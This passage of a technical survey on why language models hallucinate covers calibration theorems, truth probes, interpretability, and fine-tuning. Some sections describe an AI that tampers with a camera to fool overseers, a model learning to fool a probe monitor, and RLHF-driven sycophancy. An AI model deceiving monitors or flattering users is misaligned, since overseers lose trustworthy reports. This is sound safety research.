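To get a figure for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible ones, and that the text either gives that answer or abstains. Their proof rests on a neat observation. If the text never answers a question, the training algorithm has no access to the answer, so one can imagine the world choosing it after training has finished. On such questions no model can judge better than chance. Its misclassification rate is at least about half the share of questions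 that the text leaves unanswered, and doubling it gives that share, which the singleton rate estimates. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. They also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate stays below a similar upper limit. It memorises every answer in the text. For each other question, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

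| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs on at least | The best-case learner errs on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The paper's summary of this case, "at least 20%", leaves out the correction terms. The figure for a million examples is low because the proof is loose at that size, so it doesn't show that smaller texts are safer.

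In the theorem, the best-case learner correctly recalls every fact it has seen once. Its errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text, and the singletons only indicate how many such people to expect. A real model will also forget some of what it saw once, which adds to the errors. The bound also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the text, so a model will probably do worse if users ask mainly about private individuals and may do better if they ask about celebrities.

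Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. A calibrated model abstains on a given question as often as writers do, whether or not it has the answer. If writers abstain 30% of the time when asked about obscure people, the model does too, and guesses the other 70% of the time.

### Varying the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They copied each fact in a list a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts very many copies and most facts few. They then sampled training sets from these copies. They could set the singleton rate by changing the distribution's shape.

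The researchers' simplest models choose each item in a record by looking only at the item before it. The researchers trained these models on 10,000 IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can link an actor to a real co-star, then link the co-star to a film that the actor was not in. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also increased, which may be why the errors stopped well short of 100%.

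They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Each biography gave a name and six facts, such as a birth date and an employer. The researchers measured false statements in free writing separately from errors in completing a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". For T5-Small, the model whose results they report in detail, lower singleton rates led to faster learning, fewer false statements and better recall.

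The theory also implies that a model could hallucinate less if it were miscalibrated in the right way. To test this, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate at about 28% and trained T5-Small normally for two thirds of the run. For the last third, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. False statements in free writing fell by roughly 40%, probably because the model assigned too high a probability to the repeated facts and so wrote about them more and about half-learned facts less.

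The timing mattered, and it mattered differently for different designs:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | little or no change | fewer false statements |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 8–10% fewer false statements | more false statements |

Repeating examples at both stages helped none of them. T5 uses one network to read its input and another to write. GPT-2, like most current chatbots, uses a single network that works from left to right, so the 8–10% figure is more relevant to chatbots, and repeating examples late could make things worse.

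Repetition also has drawbacks. T5-Small's errors on prompted questions roughly levelled off once the repetition began, while without it they kept falling. The setting that Miao and Kearns recommend cut false statements by up to 38% but took 1.5 times the computation, and one that cut them by up to 62% took 2.5 times. A model may also bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The researchers compare this to Golden Gate Claude, an Anthropic demonstration in which amplifying one internal feature made a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. Developers usually delete duplicates so that models learn general patterns instead of memorising examples, and the study did not test how repetition affects skills such as arithmetic.

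A more basic limitation is that the method changes what the model writes about. In free writing, the model can keep to familiar people. It can't do that when a user asks for a particular person's birthday, and repeating other people's biographies does not supply the date. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the theory than for repetition as a remedy.

Deleting duplicates from the training text can turn every fact into a singleton (a fact that appears only once), and adding copies can reduce the number of singletons to zero, but neither changes which facts are missing. A developer should therefore count independent mentions in the original text, treating ten copies of one web page as a single mention.

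### Keeping to what the text contains

Since one kind of miscalibration reduced hallucination, it is worth asking whether any kind would do. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it would not. They define a model's innovation rate as the share of its output that does not appear in the training text. If the text is free of errors, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that the reverse is nearly true as well. Suppose that at most K statements are true, and that all |U| statements missing from the text are equally likely to be among them. Then any one of those has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, and on average

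hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

About one in 365 of the birthday statements missing from the training text is true, so about 99.7% of those a model adds are false. A model that answers "4 July" for everyone it knows nothing about is badly miscalibrated, but it is wrong just as often as one that spreads its guesses over the year. More training text does not weaken this result, and it helps only if the model then makes fewer statements that the text doesn't contain.

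Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. However, the judges (a human and four language models) only had to say whether an output could be a review, so the test measured coherence more than truth. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that all missing statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption may not hold for a model that has learned to add, which innovates whenever it solves a new sum but may be right every time. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

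A model that only repeated true training text would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use. Several theorists have asked how much breadth a model must give up to produce only valid output. As Das and Srivastava recount, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied a generator that sees valid examples from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its errors. They proved that such a generator can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even though identifying the language from the examples is impossible in general.

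For example, suppose a generator sees the numbers 4, 8 and 16. The rule might be powers of two, multiples of four or even numbers, and 32 is valid under all three. If the generator continues with only powers of two, such as 64 and 128, it will never make a mistake, but if the rule is even numbers it will never produce 6 or 12. OpenAI's preprint cites this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text either produces some invalid output or fails to cover everything that is valid.

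In science, the statements lost this way could be the valuable ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all missing statements are equally likely to be true. It adds a set of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them makes, on average, one discovery for every error. At 20%, it makes one for every four errors.

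They fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and DNA sequence edits with given effects. For materials, a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. Raising the share of singletons from 0 to 100% increased the number of correct proposals in both fields. In a further test on materials, gpt-oss-20b also made more incorrect new proposals. Only an exact match with the recorded answer counted as correct, so some of the "incorrect" formulas may describe valid materials.

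When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on the same reasoning examples three or five times, the benefit of singletons disappeared. Calibration got worse, especially where singletons were most common, and in those cases a single pass gave the most discoveries. With few singletons, the extra passes helped. The result suggests that a developer who miscalibrates a model to suppress false statements should check whether it also stops proposing true ones, although Miao and Kearns repeated examples selectively and this experiment did not.

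### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that hallucination is inevitable. The title is easy to misread as a claim about all language models. According to the OpenAI preprint, which cites Xu and colleagues (2024) among those who have argued otherwise, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, which can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. "I don't know" is also a valid answer to problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, so these problems do not change the argument. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to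 zero.

The counterexample shows that a system can avoid hallucinating, but that system would answer "I don't know" to almost any question a user might ask. The theorems do not determine how many correct answers a general assistant must withhold to avoid false ones, which is the number that matters. That number depends on how well the model can separate the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. It also depends on what post-training rewards, which is why Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer.

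The theorems are also less informative about facts that are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala point out that if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and invent fewer lunches. Much of what people ask about is also partly predictable, as when a person's home town helps predict which languages they speak. For such facts, the singleton rate may overestimate how often a model will be wrong.

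It understates the problem for other facts, and invented references are the best-known case. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so most publications appear in several places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers, and few should be singletons. In the preprint, three chatbots gave three different wrong titles for Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation, with dates from 2002 to 2007.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it means that these errors have a cause other than missing text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. If so, letting the system look up publications may help more than adding more text about them.

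Some errors involve no missing fact. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The letters are all in the question, but the model processes the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D. The judging theorem covers errors like this too, because a model that represents a task badly will misclassify statements about it. Before blaming a false answer on gaps in the text, a developer should therefore check whether the answer depends on a fact from the text and, if so, how often the text mentions it.

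### Hallucination as a faulty model of the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), gives a rival account, defining hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that becomes visible in what the system says or does. On this view, calling an answer a hallucination requires specifying what counts as true, what information the model had, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For example, a model might read a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then answer that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is an error in a summarising task because it contradicts the passage, but it is correct in a test of general knowledge.

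One objection is that treating hallucination as a matter of confidence and abstention misses the underlying fault. Suppose an agent has to complete a task on a web page, but its internal picture of the page leaves out the "Submit" button. If the agent recognises its uncertainty, it will say that it doesn't know how to proceed. It has stated nothing false, but it still can't do the task.

This is a fair point about abstention, but it does not conflict with the theorems, which concern how often a base model errs, not what would make it more capable. The paper has no experiment showing that improving a model's picture of the world reduces hallucination more than other methods do. It is also slightly inconsistent about guessing. Its formal definition counts any false claim in the output as a hallucination, but elsewhere it treats a confident answer from a model that "may know it is uncertain"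 as a different kind of error, caused by bad incentives.

Birthdays are a hard case for this account. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has no false belief about the person, because its probabilities correctly reflect its lack of information. The falsehood appears only when the system picks a date and states it as fact. The web agent, by contrast, is wrong about what is on the page. Abstaining would prevent a false statement in both cases, but the system would need a source for the date to answer the birthday question.

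## Whether a model holds the right answer when it gives a wrong one

No prompt will get a model to give a birthday that its training text left out. But a model can also give a wrong answer about a fact that it did learn. For example, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

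A model "holds" an answer here if it contains enough information to pick that answer out from plausible wrong ones, whatever it writes. An accuracy score counts an error the same way whether the model lacks the right answer or holds it but writes a wrong one, yet these failures call for different remedies. If the fact is missing, the remedies include more training text, a larger model that retains more of it, and retrieved documents. If the model already holds the fact, it may be enough to let the model reason before it answers, or to use post-training to make the fact easier to recall.

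### Asking the same question many times

The simplest test is to ask a question repeatedly and group the answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did to measure confidence. Researchers often summarise the result as semantic entropy, one of the measures that *LUMOS* (2026) reviews:

−Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give 2.3. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. A low value shows only that it is consistent, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time.

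When a model answers the same question many times, the right answer sometimes appears among many wrong ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the model holds the fact but has trouble reaching it. The paper reports that recall became much more reliable when a model's own rare correct answers were rewarded through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. But a rare correct answer can also be luck. A model that picks birthdays at random has a 94% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 tries. Rewarding that lucky guess would also teach the model the date, so a developer should check whether recall also improves on questions that weren't used in training.

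The opposite inference is risky too. A model may never produce the right answer in 1,000 tries and still be able to recognise it.

### Asking the model to rate its own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions, then asked them whether each answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true". With worked examples in the prompt, the largest model (52 billion parameters) gave fairly well-calibrated values of P(True). Without examples, the values were typically close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them improved its judgments on tasks with short answers.

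They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. The table shows the AUC of the largest model's predictions, which is the chance that a question it could usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually couldn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

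| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to stories, so a developer who trains a model to recognise its limits on one kind of question has to test it on other kinds too.

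A model's low rating of an answer can indicate that the answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't supply the right one. Testing whether the model holds the right answer requires showing it that answer along with plausible wrong ones and comparing its ratings. Post-training can distort these ratings, like any other output, as happened with GPT-4's probabilities.

### Reading the model's internal activity

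As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built one of the simplest kinds. They averaged the activations for a set of true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

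θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Training the probe produces a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction. In Meta's LLaMA-2 models, the activations for true and false statements about simple matters, such as which country a city is in, formed clearly separate groups.

A probe like this might detect likely text instead of true text. Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences to rule that out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives France the highest probability of any country. Among statements about what Spanish words mean, the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.95, but it was −0.89 when the statements contained "not". A probe that works on both sets can't simply be measuring probability.

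They also tested whether the activations affect what the model writes. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to label the statement true or false. Then they replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Changing the activations at the end of the sentence moved the model towards "true", so the model seems to use the information in them.

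Probes can be more accurate than a model's own ratings. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) got its best results by probing the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, detected errors with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for P(True), the model's own rating of its answer, and 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

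#### Where probes stop working

The truth direction can change with the type of statement. In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite in that model but matched in the 70-billion-parameter one. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes worked across tasks only when the tasks needed similar skills, and otherwise did no better than output probabilities.

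*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that different neurons predict hallucination in different subject areas. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes transferred between some of these kinds but not others, yet a single probe trained on all five worked well. So a probe that fails on a new subject may have missed a general truth direction, and varied training data should help. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved performance on new tasks.

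Training a probe on more data helps less if truth always coincides with some other property in that data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the character's false statements. Tests on datasets built so that truth conflicted with another property showed that many probes tracked whether the model was following instructions, or how likely its response was.

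*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can pass tests on data like its training data and then fail on other data, even though another linear readout could still recover the truth. Establishing what a probe measures requires test cases that separate the properties it might be tracking. To separate truth from instruction-following, for example, a developer could include true statements that break an instruction and false ones that follow it.

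### Answers that models hold but rarely give

A model can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, so *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. It pairs every correct answer with every wrong one and counts how often a given method scores the correct one higher. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its activations gets more pairs right than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

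They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it never appeared. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Google's Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

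| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (counted as correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

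Across the three models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This limits the gain from sampling many answers and letting a probe choose one, which raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

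#### How much of this knowledge is really hidden

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, which looks like hidden knowledge.

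The model's probability of "yes" relative to "no" was higher for valid conclusions, and this difference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The model was too biased toward "yes" overall. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81.0% without using the activations. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

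Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as the probes did. These models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many of the errors from the text alone.

This is a good reason to compare any probe with output probabilities and surface features first, but it does not explain away the result on facts. Gekhman and colleagues already compared their probe with output probabilities, and they measured rankings, which don't change when a constant is added to every score. Also, one study tested recall and the other logic. Both used small models, so neither shows how much hidden knowledge today's leading models have.

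#### Missing and unrecalled facts in larger models

Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders read activations, so Calderon and colleagues used questions alone. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking each question eight times. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually produced it when given the Wikipedia passage that precedes it, in at least one of two formats. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four plain questions about it correctly, two in each direction.

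Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they didn't reason first. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. But some kinds of question were harder than others. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, which suggests that they can recognise answers they fail to produce.

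Rare facts showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Missing facts were a bigger problem in the smaller Gemma 3 models, where the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

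In models built for reasoning, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of facts that were not encoded. None of the questions required several steps of inference, so the reasoning probably helped the model find a stored fact. A developer can run the same test by asking a failed question again with the source passage, in reverse, as multiple choice, and with reasoning. If the model fails every version, more text or retrieval is more likely to help than further training on how to answer.

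The result does not contradict the theorems about rare facts, because Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects and other pages often repeat what it contains.

### Known and unknown names

A model can also hold information about whether it knows something, and that information can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They approximated parts of the network with units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how the features affect one another.

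One group of features leads the model to decline to answer, and it seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group. The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin and declined to say which sport he plays. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

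The same mechanism can also produce a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features for declining to answer. When the researchers inhibited the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined. It did not produce a correct title, so the experiment does not show whether the model held one.

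This is probably only part of the mechanism. Turning on the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than normal activity. The tracing method has given the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it has tried.

Other work suggests that pretraining creates the signal and post-training teaches the model to use it when declining questions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions for known and unknown names in a base model, and showed that they affect refusals in the chat model built from it. Some models may lack this connection between the signal and refusal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied a family of Polish models that wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, although their activations separated real from invented names almost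 perfectly. The signal was already strong at 1.5 billion parameters, but the models still almost never refused at 11 billion. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) studied Google's Gemma-4-12B, which does decline some questions, and could push its refusals to either extreme by changing its internal representation of how familiar a name was.

A developer could use this signal to train a model to abstain on unfamiliar names. That approach is limited because a name can be familiar even when the particular fact is not, as in the Karpathy case.

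### Whether predicting text can give a model knowledge

Some critics doubt that a system trained to predict text can know anything. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, because they define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to build a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

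Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that systems like ChatGPT are indifferent to truth because their purpose is to produce text that looks right. On this view, "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

The usual reply is that predicting text well requires a model of what the text describes. In a small example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Replacing the features would not have changed the answer if the model were only reciting a memorised phrase, so it must represent the state separately from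 the words in the prompt. The researchers also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating alongside this representation.

This evidence answers part of each objection by showing that prediction can produce an internal structure that matches facts about the world and affects the answer. Bender and Koller can reply that this structure, learned only from text, still has no connection to the actual Dallas or Texas. That dispute is about what should count as meaning, which matters less to a developer than whether the model has the information and uses it to answer.

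The charge of indifference is right about the next-token loss, which has no term for truth, but a model trained on that loss may still represent truth. The Bielik models seem to do what Hicks and colleagues describe, since they wrote biographies despite an internal sign that the athletes were unfamiliar. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a similar sign to decline. Whether a model is indifferent to truth therefore also depends on its later training, and has to be tested.

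### Training a model to report what it holds

Training a model to report the answers it holds may fail where it matters most, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. The system has to represent the tampering internally to predict that video correctly.

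Its developers want to ask whether the diamond is still there. They add a component, called the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
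- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

Like Friedl and colleagues' two code-judging models, these reporters give the same answers and have the same loss as long as people judge the training cases correctly. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. In that case, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond was stolen, and the human simulator's answer is that it is safe.

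Mistakes in the labels make matters worse because training then favours the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator can still match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 980.

This worst-case argument doesn't show that training will produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues think translating could plausibly be the most natural solution. But the argument applies to probes as well as reporters, since a probe trained on human labels may learn which statements people accept. Testing the probe on questions where people's beliefs are wrong would expose this. Developers can do this for known misconceptions, using labellers who have looked up the answers, but not for questions that nobody can yet check.

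### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

Prasad and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire put probes to a more ambitious use. Long answers contain many claims, and checking each one with web searches is expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), they trained Gemma-3-12B with rewards from probes instead. The method works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates the probability that each is false.
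2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a chance to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Another probe estimates whether the withdrawal or correction has dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for readability and relevance.

The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps then cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had judged every attempt.

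The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. Most of the benefit depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one.

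Some of the gain needs no reward training. The original Gemma, with the same probes and its own corrections inserted, improved about as much as the trained model did without inserted corrections (31%). The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of the hallucinations they caught, the system corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and mishandled 42%.

The trained model had a lower error rate while making about as many claims. Without inserted corrections, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on ten standard tests stayed within about a point of the original model's, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The probes were also better than Gemma's own ratings at selecting corrections. When the system picked the best of 256 corrections using Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10, the success rate was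 nearly 15 points lower than when it used the probes.

If the probe reads the model being trained, the main danger is that the model learns to change its internal activity so that false claims register as true. It would then earn the reward without becoming more truthful, and the probe would no longer work as a monitor. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the text written by the model being trained. Training cannot alter the copy, so the model can influence the probe only through what it writes.

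The model could still learn to write corrections that mislead the probe. The researchers found no sign of this after 360 training steps, because Gemini also judged more of the corrections successful as training went on. They acknowledge that the problem might appear with further training.

Gemini's judgment is also a weak point of the evaluation, because Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If it wrongly accepts a kind of claim, the probes can learn to accept it, the model is rewarded for writing it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. This is the human simulator again, with Gemini in place of the human. The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand, which should catch some of these errors. A stronger test would use claims checked without Gemini, especially ones that Gemini tends to get wrong.

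## Fine-tuning on chosen answers and human ratings

In most post-training, developers either train the model on good answers written by people or other models (supervised fine-tuning), or compare several answers to the same request and train the model towards the preferred ones. Neither method involves reading the model's activations. Both can make a model better at stating facts it already holds, but they can also teach it to state things it has no information about.

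### Answers with facts the model lacks

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to chosen answers. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions about people's birthdays, with correct answers, and the base model has no information about 300 of the people. None of the answers is "I don't know", so the model with the lowest loss always gives a date. It may also memorise the 300 new dates, but these don't help it answer questions about anyone else.

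Gekhman, working with another team, tested this before *Inside-Out*, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned models to answer factual questions without consulting documents, and varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned the new facts significantly more slowly than facts they already held, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. Because models learn the new facts late, a developer can avoid some of this increase by stopping training early.

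*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) examines what form wrong answers take. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, its response imitates those it saw for unknown questions during fine-tuning. The next-token loss explains why. Suppose that 200 multiple-choice questions in the training set are unfamiliar to the model, and the right answer is B for 120 of them. If the model can recognise these questions as unfamiliar but has no other clue to the answers, its loss on them is lowest when it gives B a probability of 60%. It will then favour B on new unfamiliar questions too. If the developer replaces those 200 answers with "I don't know", minimising the same loss teaches the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

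Learning new facts can also affect a model's unrelated answers. According to the same review, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learned new facts, the names in those facts became much more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

The usual remedy is for developers to ask the model each question before training on it. They keep the examples the model can answer and replace the other answers with an abstention, such as "I don't know." *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which fine-tuning on facts the model was likely to get right gave better test accuracy than fine-tuning on everything, and preserved more of the model's prior knowledge.

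This remedy depends on how accurately the developer tests which facts the model has learned. Calderon and colleagues found that, when answering without reasoning, even strong models often fail to recall facts they have learned. A developer who sorted examples by direct answers would therefore train the model to abstain on some of those facts. The labels also apply only to the model tested, since a larger model may have learned many of the facts marked as unknown and a smaller one may lack facts marked as known.

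### What ratings reward

Ratings avoid one weakness of written answers, because the model writes the candidates itself and people only have to choose between them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Truth affects the score only through the raters' choices.

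Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this does when a user states a false belief. If training reached its optimum, the model would give an answer y with a probability proportional to

q₀(y) × e^(β r(y))

where q₀(y) is the answer's probability before this training and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose that answers agreeing with the user score one point higher than answers correcting the user. The table shows how often the trained model would agree.

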